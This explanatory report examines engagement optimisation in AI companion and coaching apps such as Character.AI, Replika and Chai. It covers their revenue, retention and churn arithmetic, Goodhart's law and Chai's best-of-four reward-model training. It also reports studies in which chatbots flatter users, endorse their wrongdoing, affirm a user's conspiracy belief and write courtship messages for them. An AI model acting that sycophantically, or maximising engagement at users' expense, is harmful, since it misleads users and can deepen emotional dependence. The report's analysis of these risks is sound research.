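# Engagement optimisation in AI companion and coaching apps, and release gates for emotional dependence

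## Companion and coaching apps and the metrics they run on

A companion app offers a chatbot as a friend, partner or character to talk to. A coaching app offers a chatbot that helps users reach a goal or manage their mental health. The companies that make these apps track how often people come back and how they rate the chatbot's replies. Engagement optimisation means changing an app to raise those numbers. Critics worry that these changes make some users emotionally dependent on the chatbot. One possible safeguard is a release gate, a rule set in advance that blocks a new version's release unless it meets a stated condition, such as no rise in dependence.

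### The products

Luka, a San Francisco company, launched Replika in 2017. Each user gets a single companion with a name, a personality and a memory of past conversations. On Character.AI and Chai, people instead choose from a huge number of characters, many written by other users, and chat or role-play with them. On Tolan, a smaller and newer app, users talk to one cartoon alien about everyday troubles.

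Among the coaching apps, Wysa leads users through exercises drawn from cognitive behavioural therapy, and Ash, from the start-up Slingshot AI, holds open-ended conversations about mental health. The language-learning app Duolingo is closely related to these apps. According to Observer's *Duolingo CEO Luis von Ahn is Phasing out Max* (2026), by the end of the year the company will give all subscribers on its main paid plan unlimited video calls with Lily, an AI conversation partner presented as a goth teenager.

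People use apps in one category for the purposes of another. Infobae's *Character.AI será vendida en una subasta por quiebra* (2026) reports that a coalition of US states told a court in November 2026 that the chats stored by Character.AI include therapy-like conversations and disclosures of self-harm. Axios' *AI companions are filling the human connection gaps* reports that people have formed companion-like relationships with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, general chatbots that nobody designed as companions, though the companies call such use rare.

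Asking people why they use an app doesn't reliably show whether they treat it as a companion. CzechCrunch's *Svěřují mu svá největší tajemství* describes a Stanford survey of 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI. Fewer than 12% gave companionship as their main reason, yet more than half described the chatbot as a friend, a companion or a romantic partner.

### How many people use them, and for how long

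Character.AI has the best-documented figures because it filed for bankruptcy protection on 12 October 2026, and its chief executive, Colin Adams, had to describe the business under oath. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that he declared about 12 million monthly active users, who spend an average of about 120 minutes a day on the app. His predecessor, Karandeep Anand, had earlier given figures of 20 million users and 80 minutes. The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones* compared those 80 minutes with 95 for TikTok, 84 for YouTube and 70 for Instagram. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) still cited over 20 million users in a complaint filed in January.

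The audience may not have shrunk by two fifths, nor time per user risen by half, as the figures suggest. The company spent several months from October 2025 removing under-18s from open-ended chat, and Rijo points out that it is unclear from the declaration whether the new figures date from before or after. It is also unclear whether the average time covers everyone active in the month or only people who opened the app on a given day, which would make it higher. The average would also rise if casual users left, even if nobody chatted for longer.

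Character.AI is still running. The Character.AI Team's *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names a buyer that bid over $32 million and intends to keep operating the app, subject to a court hearing on 7 and 8 December.

Other companies publish numbers that are harder to use. Replika reports more than 42 million users, up from "over 40 million" in its May statement *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life* (2026). This figure appears to include everyone who ever signed up. Character.AI's equivalent total is about 163 million, nearly fourteen times its monthly audience, so Replika's monthly users could be a small fraction of 42 million. Tolan claims a little over 250,000 monthly users.

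All of these apps have far fewer users than ChatGPT, which has more than 1.2 billion a week, according to company data given to Bloomberg and reported in Sostav's *Число пользователей с платной подпиской на ChatGPT превысило 100 млн* (2026). If 1% of them used it mainly for companionship, they would match Character.AI's whole audience. Psychiatric Times' *Uses and Abuses of Chatbot Companionship* (2026) cites a 2025 poll in which about 16% of US adults used AI companions.

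Two hours a day is also far from typical of companion users. Scientific American's *What Are AI Chatbot Companions Doing to Our Mental Health?* reports an MIT Media Lab survey of 404 regular users. Only 15% logged on every day, 42% did so a few times a week, and more than 90% said their sessions lasted under an hour. Self-reports of screen time are unreliable, and someone can have several sessions in a day, but the likeliest explanation is that a minority of very heavy users raises Character.AI's average. Adams said that usage "varies widely".

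### How the apps earn money

Most companion apps are free to start and charge for more use or extra features. *Replika AI Companion*, a directory listing checked in December 2026, puts Replika's free allowance at around 100 messages and lists prices of $79.99 a year for unlimited chat and $89.99 for extra call time and selfies. Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes a paid version of Replika in which the user can change the chatbot's status to romantic partner. Tolan's plans run from $10 to more than $200 a month. Character.AI offers unlimited free messages and sells extras from $4.99 a month, according to *Character.AI Reviews, Pricing & Alternatives*, another listing in the same directory.

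Few people pay. Character.AI's subscriptions brought in $2.8 million in August 2026. If every subscriber paid at least $4.99, the app had at most about 560,000 subscribers, under 5% of its monthly users. Few people pay for general chatbots either. NDTV Profit's *ChatGPT Has A New Challenger* (2026) cites an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that 4.5% of US consumers had a paid personal subscription to ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in August.

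Advertising lets companion apps earn revenue from users who don't subscribe. Character.AI put advertisements in its app in mid-2025 and added in-app purchases in early 2026, according to Playtech's *Character.AI a ajuns în faliment* (2026). Its monthly advertising revenue rose from about $0.5 million in July 2025 to about $2.5 million in August 2026, close to half of its total monthly revenue.

Each of these sources of income rewards return visits in a different way. A monthly subscription brings in money until the user cancels, so the company needs the app to stay worth having but gains nothing directly from extra hours of use. A yearly subscriber pays upfront, so the company most needs them to value the app when the plan is due for renewal. One-off purchases, such as a new outfit for the character, depend on the user being in the app and caring about the character. Advertising ties income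 most closely to time spent, since a longer session has room for more advertisements.

But the company also pays for the computing behind every reply. Business Today's *Character.AI bankruptcy explained* (2026) reports that Character.AI spent $56.1 million on computing between January and August 2026, or about $7 million a month. Spread over 12 million users, that is roughly 58 cents per user per month, compared with revenue of 44 cents per user in August, its best month. Overall, the company was losing $8–9 million a month. Heavy use by people who paid nothing was therefore a financial burden, which the company tried to reduce by using simpler models for some conversations.

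Retention matters more to companion app companies than time spent in the app, because under every business model they want people to keep coming back. Extra minutes don't always add profit, despite the common claim that they do. On a flat subscription, the most profitable user is someone who chats a little and never cancels.

### Retention, churn and what a month is worth

Engagement is how much people use a product, counted in messages, minutes or sessions. Retention is whether they keep using it. Day-N retention is the share of a day's new users who are active N days later. If 1,000 people first open an app on 1 June and 100 of them use it on 1 July, its day-30 retention is 10%. Some companies count only users who are active on exactly that day, while others count anyone active on that day or later, which gives a higher number for the same behaviour.

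Harper Zhu, co-founder of the companion game Bside, reports in *Retention in an AI Companion Game Deconstructed* (2026) that mobile apps in general keep about 26% of new users to day 1 and 11–13% to day 7. She says most companion products struggle to hold those levels once the excitement of a launch fades. Bside's own figures for July 2026 are about 60% and 25%. These are internal data from someone with a product to promote, but even Bside loses about three quarters of its new users within a week. For a therapy app, losses on that scale mean that most people leave before a course of treatment could help them.

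Churn is the same idea applied to paying customers: the share of subscribers who cancel in a given period, usually a month. Small changes in it are worth a lot of money. Suppose a subscription costs $10 a month and 20% of subscribers cancel after each payment. Everyone pays in the first month, 80% pay in the second, 64% in the third, and so on. Adding up the series

1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 1 / 0.2 = 5

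gives an expected 5 months of payments, or $50 per subscriber. In general the expected number of months is 1 divided by the churn rate. If the company gets churn down to 15%, the figure becomes 1 / 0.15, about 6.7 months, or $67. Revenue per subscriber has risen by a third, with no change in price and nothing spent on finding new customers.

The formula assumes that the same share of subscribers cancels every month. In practice, the least committed tend to leave first, so churn falls among those who remain, and a long-standing subscriber is worth more than the average. The formula also leaves out costs. If each month of chat costs $4 to generate, the two figures drop to $30 and $40, but the gain is still a third.

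### Approval signals, reward models, A/B tests and releases

Retention takes days or weeks to observe, whereas approval signals are immediate. These signals are users' verdicts on replies, given as a thumbs-up, a star rating, or a choice between two answers shown side by side. They are convenient for training because they are easy to collect in bulk and each is tied to a particular piece of text.

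A company that wants to use its users' verdicts on replies usually builds a reward model, a separate AI model that predicts how well users would like a reply. Engineers train it on a large number of past replies and the verdicts users gave them, so that it can score replies nobody has rated. The company can then have the chatbot draft several replies and show only the one with the highest score, or it can train the chatbot itself to produce high-scoring replies more often.

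The score predicts whatever the engineers collected, such as thumbs-ups or whether the user sent another message. These data don't show whether the user slept well or called a friend. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, warn that pushing too hard for human approval can make models deceptive or sycophantic. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. Alex Cardinell, who runs the companion app Nomi, told Axios that sycophancy remains the hardest problem in the field.

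Companies run A/B tests to find out whether a change has worked. They split users at random into groups, give each group a different version and compare what the groups do. Suppose 10,000 people get the current chatbot and 10,000 get a new one, and after 30 days 1,000 of the first group and 1,100 of the second are still active. Day-30 retention is then 10% for the current version and 11% for the new one. If both versions retained users equally well, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty, so most companies would conclude that the new version keeps more people.

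Zhu found that on days when Bside's players sent their character on an adventure, they were 5.4 percentage points more likely to be back a week later than on days when they chatted. She calls this a correlation because adventures attract the players who were already most invested. An A/B test would remove that problem by assigning adventures at random, which would justify a causal conclusion.

A release makes a version of an app available to its users in general. The new version may contain a different model, a change to the written instructions that set a character's manner, or a new kind of notification. Companies often release a version to a few percent of users and then to everyone, running the A/B test during this process. Companies that make other kinds of apps run such tests too. Duolingo's chief executive told shareholders in November 2026 that a limited-time toy hunt was "one of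 our biggest experiment wins for getting learners to complete more lessons".

### What counts as emotional dependence

In this report, emotional dependence means a user's attachment to a chatbot that is both hard to reduce and harmful to their relationships, wellbeing or ability to carry out their duties. Bengio and colleagues describe it more clinically, as involving intense emotional need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, self-deception and persistent negative feelings. Their description concerns the user's inner state, while the definition used here relies on what the user or someone close to them could report, such as whether the user has tried and failed to cut down and what they have given up.

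Frequent use alone doesn't amount to emotional dependence. Somebody who role-plays for two hours every evening but drops it without trouble during a busy week has a time-consuming hobby. Fondness isn't enough either. In the survey that Axios cites, nearly 80% of people aged 18 to 34 had some experience of chatbots for companionship, but fewer than 10% of those aged 25 to 34, the highest share of any group, felt an emotional bond. Even for them, the bond may do no harm. Grief is harder to judge. When the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023, dozens of its users told the researcher Jaime Banks about the loss, and many were struggling. But people also grieve for friends on whom they never depended in any harmful sense, so distress at a loss is evidence of attachment but doesn't show whether the attachment was harmful.

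A user with an ordinary habit, by contrast, may open the app every night out of routine and feel a slight pull when they skip it, but lose nothing whether they open it or not. It is no longer an ordinary habit when the same user stays up until three in the morning, knows that their work is suffering, resolves to stop, and returns the next night.

Psychologists have questionnaires for telling these cases apart, and companies have automated tests, but usage logs barely separate them because a hobbyist, a habitual user and a dependent user can all count as retained on day 30. The best-known company estimate, from OpenAI, is based on the content of conversations instead. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI found possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in about 0.15% of weekly users. If that share still held for today's 1.2 billion weekly users, it would be about 1.8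 million people. It is unknown how many of them are dependent in the sense defined here, because harm to a person's relationships or duties often doesn't appear in the chat.

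## When approval and return visits do and do not track wellbeing

Usage logs can't show which users are dependent, but return visits and approval may still indicate how users are doing overall, because people tend to return to things that help them and approve of replies they found useful. Both measures become less reliable guides to wellbeing the harder a company works to raise them.

### Goodhart's law and the Bing bug

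According to Goodhart's law, a measure that tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. The British economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, after statistical relationships that had looked reliable broke down when officials tried to use them for control.

An app's retention can rise because the chatbot has become more useful or because it has become harder to put down, and the team can't tell which from the retention figure alone. Suppose a team tries a hundred changes a year and keeps the ones that raise day-30 retention. At first, many of these will be real improvements, such as a better memory for what the user said last week. As the easy improvements run out, a growing share of the changes that raise retention will do so by making the app harder to leave, even if nobody on the team intends that.

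Usage and revenue can rise when a product gets worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes a bug in an experiment on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, that gave some users very poor search results. Queries per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people searched again when they couldn't find what they wanted, and clicked more on the advertisements, which looked better next to the bad results. Bing's executives had made its share of all web searches and its revenue per search two of their main long-term goals. Judged by those goals, the broken version looked like a success.

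To work out which number to trust, Kohavi and colleagues split the month's queries into three factors:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

Suppose a search engine has 1,000 users who each have 10 sessions a month and make 2 queries per session, for a total of 20,000 queries. A bug that raises queries per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22,000. But if frustrated users then come back only 9 times a month, the total drops to 19,800, below where it started. A short experiment detects the rise in queries per session but can easily miss the drop in visits. Bing's team therefore chose sessions per user as the key metric to raise, on the assumption that satisfied users come back more often. They wanted queries per session to fall, provided people were still finding their answers.

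The same split helps with chatbots, up to a point. Someone who needs ten messages to get a breathing exercise out of a coaching app is worse served than someone who needs two. In a companion app, the conversation is what the user came for, so a long session is neither a sign of failure nor proof of success. Return visits are also weaker evidence of satisfaction for companion apps than for search engines. A dissatisfied Bing user could switch to Google in seconds, but someone who has talked to one companion for a year would have to give up the character and their shared history to leave.

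### Wanting to stop and carrying on

Bing's remedy also assumes that people come back only to things they are glad to have used. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, built a mathematical model of what happens when that assumption fails. In their example, a party guest absent-mindedly eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, which may be what the guest hoped to avoid. Like the host, the company in the model wants its users to be happy but can only observe what they do.

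Each user has two sets of preferences. The impulsive set responds to whatever is in front of them. The considered set takes in the whole session and what else they could be doing, and Kleinberg and colleagues count it as what the user really wants. They had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but the model carries over to chatbots if each exchange of messages counts as one item. It has four quantities:

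- *v* is the average value of an exchange, by the user's considered preferences, while they still have a reason to be there.
- *W* is the value of whatever they would otherwise do with the time.
- *q* is the chance, after each exchange, that they still have a considered reason to go on.
- *p* is the chance that an exchange sets off an impulse to continue regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this moreishness.

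A session then has two parts. The user first has an average of 1/(1−*q*) exchanges that they want, and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that, impulse keeps them there for another *p*/(1−*p*) exchanges on average, each of which costs them *W*. Adding the parts together gives

average session length = 1/(1−*q*) + *p*/(1−*p*)

net benefit to the user = (*v*−*W*)/(1−*q*) − *pW*/(1−*p*)

Moreishness, the pull to keep going, makes the session longer and the benefit smaller. Users in the model can foresee this, and they don't visit if the net benefit would be negative.

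With *q* = 0.8, *W* = 1 and *v* = 2, the user wants five exchanges and gains 1 from each. The table shows what happens as moreishness rises. In the third column, the value of an exchange, *v*, stays at 2. In the fourth, more moreish exchanges are also more enjoyable, so *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*.

| Moreishness (*p*) | Average session length | Net benefit, value fixed | Net benefit, value rising |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
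| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 | 3.3 |
| 0.9 | 0 (user stays away) | would be −4 | would be −0.4 |

A company that watched only session length would see steady progress from 5 to 10, then a sudden collapse. Yet every step towards 10 leaves the user worse off if value is fixed, and only the first step helps them if value rises, which is a simple example of Goodhart's law.

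Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging version of a product can differ from the most beneficial one for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold people's considered interest for longer while giving them less per item, as when a long series of instructional videos replaces one short video. A coaching programme that spreads one session's advice over five sessions would do the same. They also prove that if no version is very moreish and all versions offer about the same value per item, the most engaging version is close to the best one for users.

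In the model, return visits are a better measure of wellbeing than minutes spent, because users' considered preferences decide whether they visit at all. A company that sees sessions lengthen while fewer people visit therefore has reason to suspect moreishness. But this inference rests on two assumptions that are doubtful for companion apps.

One assumption is that opening the app is a considered decision. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation out of their model, and they note that content embedded in other platforms can reach people who never chose to visit. A companion app's notifications may work similarly.

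The other is that *W*, the value of the rest of the user's life, stays constant. Suppose someone loses a few friendships through heavy use and *W* falls from 1 to 0.5. With *v* at 2 and *p* at 0.5, the net benefit of a visit rises from 4 to 7. The user now has more reason to come back, even though the app hasn't improved and their life outside it has got worse. Emotional dependence can look like this, and it would count as success if the app were judged by retention.

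Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song estimated in *Digital Addiction* (2022) that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. In their randomised experiment, people who could limit their own future screen time used social media substantially less, which suggests they had been using it more than they wanted. People who were temporarily paid to cut down also used it less after the payments stopped, a sign of habit.

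For somebody who uses an app for 70 minutes a day, 31% would mean that about 22 minutes come from a failure of self-control. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of value, but far from meaningless, since the other 48 minutes don't come from that failure. The estimate depends on an economic model that Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fitted to their results, and it may not transfer to companion apps. Chatting could be less prone to self-control problems because the user has to write something to keep it going, while a video feed can play by itself. It could also be more prone to them, because people get attached to companions more readily than to feeds.

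### What chatbot users reward

Approval signals have a more basic weakness than return visits. Users usually give their verdict before they find out how the advice worked.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, 1,605 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes adapted from a Reddit forum, whose members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot set up to do one or the other.

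People who got the sycophantic version were more convinced that they were right than the other group, by 62% and 43% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the live chat. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 28% and 21% in the imagined disputes and 10% in the live chat. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who got disapproving replies. Yet they rated the quality of the replies 9–15% higher, and in the imagined disputes and the live chat they were about 13% more inclined to return with similar questions.

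Participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective" or "fair", and users can't mark flattery down if they don't recognise it. A plainer tone didn't change the chatbot's effect on their judgement, and neither did telling them whether a person or an AI had written the reply.

The experiments are good evidence that people approve more of replies that agree with them, but weaker evidence about wellbeing. They compared endorsement with disapproval and included no neutral reply, so some of the preference may be a dislike of being told off. In the live chat, nobody had established who was at fault, and a participant whose friend had treated them badly had no reason to apologise. The effect on willingness to make amends was also smallest there, at about half a point on a seven-point scale. Cheng and colleagues asked participants whether they would return only minutes after the chat,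 and their answers are very different from day-30 retention.

They also found that, across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In cases where the Reddit forum had found the user at fault, the chatbots sided with the user 51% of the time. The models included GPT-4o, which newer models have since replaced, so these percentages don't describe today's chatbots. The finding that people prefer agreement is likely to hold for longer because it concerns users.

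*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used AI classifiers to look for "disempowerment potential" in real conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The term means the risk that a user will form false beliefs, take on value judgements that aren't their own, or act against their own values. In some conversations, the chatbot agreed with a user that a conspiracy was watching them. In others, it declared someone's partner a narcissist or wrote every message in a courtship word for word. Among 1.5 million conversations from a week in December 2025, severe potential of each type appeared in fewer than one in 1,000. Moderate or severe potential was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at roughly 8%.

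To see how users rated such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three types of risk, interactions with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-ups than average.

A conversation can have this potential without causing harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that a doctor has a similar influence over a patient's choices, and most patients are better off for it. But some transcripts contained signs that the harm had occurred. Approval was well below average where users had acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't theirs. These users often expressed regret, for instance after sending a message the chatbot had written and realising that it didn't sound like them. Approval was above average where users had adopted false beliefs. Most of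 these users still held the beliefs, so as far as they knew they had nothing to complain about. Users can therefore report harm with a thumbs-down only if they notice it and are still using the app.

People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how those who did would have rated a more careful reply to the same message. Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern within every subject area, which makes it less likely that the pattern arises just because personal conversations attract warmer ratings. Their ratings analysis provides little direct evidence about emotional dependence, because they treated attachment and reliance as separate conditions that make the three risks more likely.

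They also checked whether a reward model would pass the bias on. They used one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and had it choose among up to 32 drafts for each of 360 prompts written to invite disempowering answers. Choosing the top-scoring draft barely changed the share of disempowering replies. A chatbot therefore doesn't have to pick up users' taste for such replies if the company trains its reward model on more than raw approval. But this reward model didn't remove the problem, and a company that trained on thumbs-ups alone would have less protection.

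### The case for trusting users' choices

Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people want from what they choose. The approach has considerable merit here because users know their own lives better than the company does. Someone who comes back for a thirtieth day has had many chances to decide that the app isn't worth it, and probably understands what it does for them better than an outsider reading the transcripts.

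Some use that looks excessive makes sense once the user explains it. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (Vecchione, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used interviews, diaries and focus groups over six months to study 18 American adults who turned to general chatbots for emotional support. Participants valued the instant replies, the low cost, the lack of judgement and the help with putting feelings into words. One couldn't afford therapy at $200, or even at a reduced rate. Another didn't want to wear out friends with complaints. For most participants, the chatbot filled gaps in other support, such as the hours when a therapist wasn't available.

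The same people worried about dependence and one-sided validation, and many carried on anyway. Vecchione and colleagues describe this as a constrained choice: the participants accepted the risks because they had little else. With only 18 participants, all already regular users, the study can't show how common this is. Taking the chatbot away from someone in that position would leave them with even less support. But their continued use shows only that the chatbot is better than going without, and that can be true of a product that is much worse for them than it could be.

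Users can also recognise some problems with quality. When a GPT-4o update made ChatGPT too flattering in April 2025, users objected and OpenAI withdrew the update. This supports listening to users' feedback, but less clearly supports using their clicks as a measure of quality.

Respecting autonomy also means that an adult who enjoys an hour with a fictional character every evening shouldn't have to prove that it lowers their loneliness score, any more than a reader of novels should. Outsiders' measures of wellbeing can rest on unstated opinions about how people ought to live, for instance that a human friend always counts for more than an artificial one. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their Reddit benchmark may reflect the norms of a particular community. Sharma and colleagues accept that adults sometimes choose to defer to others and that this needn't harm them. They also argue that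 people have to discover their own values instead of receiving them from an AI.

This is a strong argument against treating heavy use as harmful in itself, but a weaker defence of engagement metrics, because respecting people's choices includes respecting what they want on reflection. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of handing a cigarette to a person who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. Helping that person stop isn't paternalistic, because the goal is their own. Participants in the screen-time experiment also set their own limits. A companion app could similarly ask users whether they want to cut down, offer them a limit, and record how many accept it.

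Even that standard has gaps. Some people may say they regret the time they spend with a companion only because their friends find it embarrassing. Others will have no regrets because they have come to believe something false, and then somebody else has to judge the facts.

### When retention is a usable proxy

Retention is a good proxy for wellbeing when users choose deliberately to return, can tell how the last visit affected them, and have alternatives to the app.

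A company can test the first of these conditions by switching off notifications for a random group of users. If many of them drift away without missing the app, the notifications accounted for part of its retention figure. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest a similar test using breaks. A user who still has a reason to be there will carry on after a suggested break, while one who was staying on impulse is more likely to leave. If many people leave, the product is probably very moreish.

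Approval and retention are reasonable guides to faults that users notice quickly, such as a chatbot being boring, rude or forgetful. Retention can also reflect second thoughts that come too late to affect a thumbs-up. For example, a user who regrets sending an ex a message the chatbot wrote may not open the app again. Neither measure is much use for faults that users struggle to recognise, such as flattery, a false belief, or a loss of contact with friends that is too gradual for them to connect with the app.

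Return visits are hard to interpret for companion apps because these apps attract people who have few alternatives. An isolated user may keep returning because they have no other company, but their visits count towards retention just as much as those of a well-connected user who chooses the app over other company. If the app has contributed to the isolation, rising retention can be a sign of harm. A company could check for this by asking new users about their social lives and asking them again some months later, including those who have stopped using the app.

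How well return visits track wellbeing also depends on whether the user's need is temporary. A companion app can be good company for years, but someone who has got over their insomnia has good reason to delete the app that helped.

A rise in retention is more informative when the company knows what caused it. An increase from 10% to 11% is probably good news if it followed the repair of a memory fault. If it followed the latest of a hundred small changes to a character's manner, and nobody can explain why users like the change, the increase alone is weak evidence that they are better off. Kleinberg and colleagues propose surveys for cases like this. Surveys produce far less data than usage logs, so a company can't easily optimise on them, but it can use them to check whether the changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. Where the two move in opposite directions, it should rely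 less on engagement.

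## Training chatbots on user behaviour

A team that tries a hundred changes a year has to think of each one. Training on user behaviour automates part of the search for improvements, using a reward model that predicts what users will do after each reply. Chai Research, which runs the companion app Chai, published an unusually detailed account of such a system in 2023. The system's models were very small by current standards, but Meta has since used the same basic components.

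### Labels from what users did next

Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, started with GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters. They trained it further on novels and other literature because training on ordinary conversations had made its replies bland. To make it more engaging, they needed many replies labelled as engaging or not. Paying annotators would have been slow and expensive, and the team doubted that annotators could judge engagement well, so they based the labels on users' behaviour.

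Their everyday measure of success was mean conversation length (MCL), the average number of exchanges in a conversation:

MCL(*D*) = (1/|*D*|) × Σ |*C*|

Here |*D*| is the number of conversations in the set *D* and |*C*| is the number of exchanges in one conversation *C*. Three conversations of 4, 10 and 16 exchanges have an MCL of 10.

The training data consisted of 50 million partial conversations, each ending with a reply from the chatbot. A conversation with ten replies appears ten times, cut off after a different reply each time. Each entry records how many more messages the user sent, whether they pressed the button that regenerates the reply, and any star rating they gave. From these records, Irvine and colleagues computed pseudo-labels, which stand in for a human annotator's verdict. For reply *i* in a conversation of *L* exchanges, the label *yᵢ* can take three forms:

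- Continuation: *yᵢ* = 1 if *i* ≤ *L* − *K*, and 0 otherwise.
- No retry: *yᵢ* = 1 if the user did not regenerate the reply, and 0 if they did.
- Rating: *yᵢ* = 1 if the user gave at least *S* stars out of four, and 0 if they gave fewer.

*K* is the number of messages the user has to send after a reply for the reply to count as engaging. With *K* = 2 and ten exchanges, the first eight replies get a 1 and the last two get a 0. Irvine and colleagues found that *K* = 2 worked better than *K* = 1, but they give the gain as "a further X% improvement", one of several unfilled placeholders in the published paper.

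User behaviour produces far more training labels than ratings do. In a blog post about the system, Chai reports serving more than 70 million replies a day, of which users regenerated about 20% and rated about 1%. That is about 14 million regenerations a day, compared with about 700,000 ratings.

Continuation labels are also crude because they don't record why a user stops or continues. If a user says they are going to bed, and the chatbot wishes them good night, its message gets a 0 when they leave, the same label as a message that bored them, while a cruel remark that starts a half-hour argument gets a 1.

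### Choosing the best of four

The reward model was a version of GPT-2, an older language model. The smallest version had 124 million parameters, about a fiftieth as many as the chatbot. It estimated the probability that a reply would earn a label of 1, given the conversation so far:

*R*(*rᵢ*) = *P*(*yᵢ* = 1 | *rᵢ* and the conversation so far)

The model was usually given only the last 256 tokens of the conversation, or roughly 200 words, because giving it more text didn't help. Its input therefore included nothing about the user beyond the last few messages.

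For each message from a user, the chatbot wrote *N* drafts and the app sent the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-*N* selection:

reply sent = the draft *r* in {*r*¹, …, *r*ᴺ} with the largest *R*(*r*)

Chai settled on *N* = 4. The table gives invented scores for four draft replies to a user who writes late in the evening that they have an early shift and are still angry with their sister. The last column is the product of the other two, which treats the events as independent. Chai instead trained a model to predict the combined event directly.

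| Draft | User replies | User doesn't regenerate | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Get some sleep. You can ring her tomorrow." | 0.50 | **0.96** | 0.48 |
| "Wait, what did she actually say?" | **0.90** | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| "She doesn't deserve you. I'd never speak to you like that." | 0.85 | 0.92 | **0.78** |
| "That is sad." | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.33 |

A model trained on continuation picks the question, one trained on retries picks the advice to sleep, and one trained on both picks the flattery. Real scores could easily lead to different choices, but none of these targets measures whether the user gets to sleep or makes up with their sister.

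Best-of-*N* selection leaves the chatbot unchanged, which limits how far it can shift replies towards higher scores. If the chatbot writes a particular reply once in 1,000 drafts, best-of-4 can send that reply at most about four times in 1,000, however high its score. Using more drafts increases the shift. Going from 4 to 16 lengthened Chai's conversations by a further 13.6%, but it also quadrupled the computation needed to write replies and risked making users wait. In a separate test, one added second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

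### The 30-day test

Chai usually compared versions over about twelve hours. To find out which label was best for retention, Irvine and colleagues ran a longer test with four groups of new users, each of at least 10,000 people. One group got the chatbot without a reward model. The others got best-of-4 selection with a reward model trained on continuation, on retries or on both. The changes after 30 days, compared with the first group, were:

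| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Share of replies regenerated | Day-30 retention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The user replies | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% (± 4.4) |
| The user doesn't regenerate | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% (± 4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% (± 4.5) |

These are relative changes, so if 10% of the first group had still been active on day 30, the figures for the others would be about 11.2%, 12.5% and 13%.

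Rewarding continuation increased conversation length more than six times as much as rewarding unregenerated replies did, but increased retention only half as much. If the margins are standard errors, the gap in retention is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real. The gap between 24.7% and 30.3% could easily be chance, so the test doesn't establish that rewarding both is better than rewarding unregenerated replies alone.

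Conversation length and retention are different targets, and a company can increase one a lot while increasing the other only a little. The paper's abstract obscures this by claiming that the method lengthens conversations by up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise in retention of more than 30%. In the month-long test, the version with the best retention lengthened conversations by only 16.8%, and the version with the longest conversations had the smallest gain in retention.

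Irvine and colleagues don't explain the difference. One guess is that a question or cliffhanger can draw out one more message that night without giving the user a reason to return the next week, while regenerating a reply clearly shows that the user was disappointed. But fewer disappointing replies can't fully explain the difference, because all three reward models cut regeneration by nearly the same amount.

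Avoiding bad replies also seems to lengthen conversations more than picking the highest-rated ones. About 84% of star ratings were the maximum of four. A reward model trained to predict ratings of at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, while one trained to predict four stars lengthened them by only 1.2%, which was within the margin of error.

A company that wants users to return next month has some commercial reason not to maximise the number of messages they send tonight, which is mildly reassuring. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure wellbeing. They did not ask users about loneliness, sleep, regret or attempts to cut down.

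### What Chai has done since

Chai launched best-of-4 in March 2023, according to its company timeline, *Strategic Round II*, which credits the method with a "huge boost" in day-30 retention. Chai's founder, William Beauchamp, said in a January 2025 Latent Space interview, *Outlasting Noam Shazeer, crowdsourcing Chai AI with >1.4m DAU*, that the company had cut the wait for test results on each new model from 30 days to about three hours. Outside developers and staff submit models, Chai shows replies from each one to about 5,000 users, and it ranks the models by which of two replies users prefer. The team could then test at least 100 models a week, up from about three.

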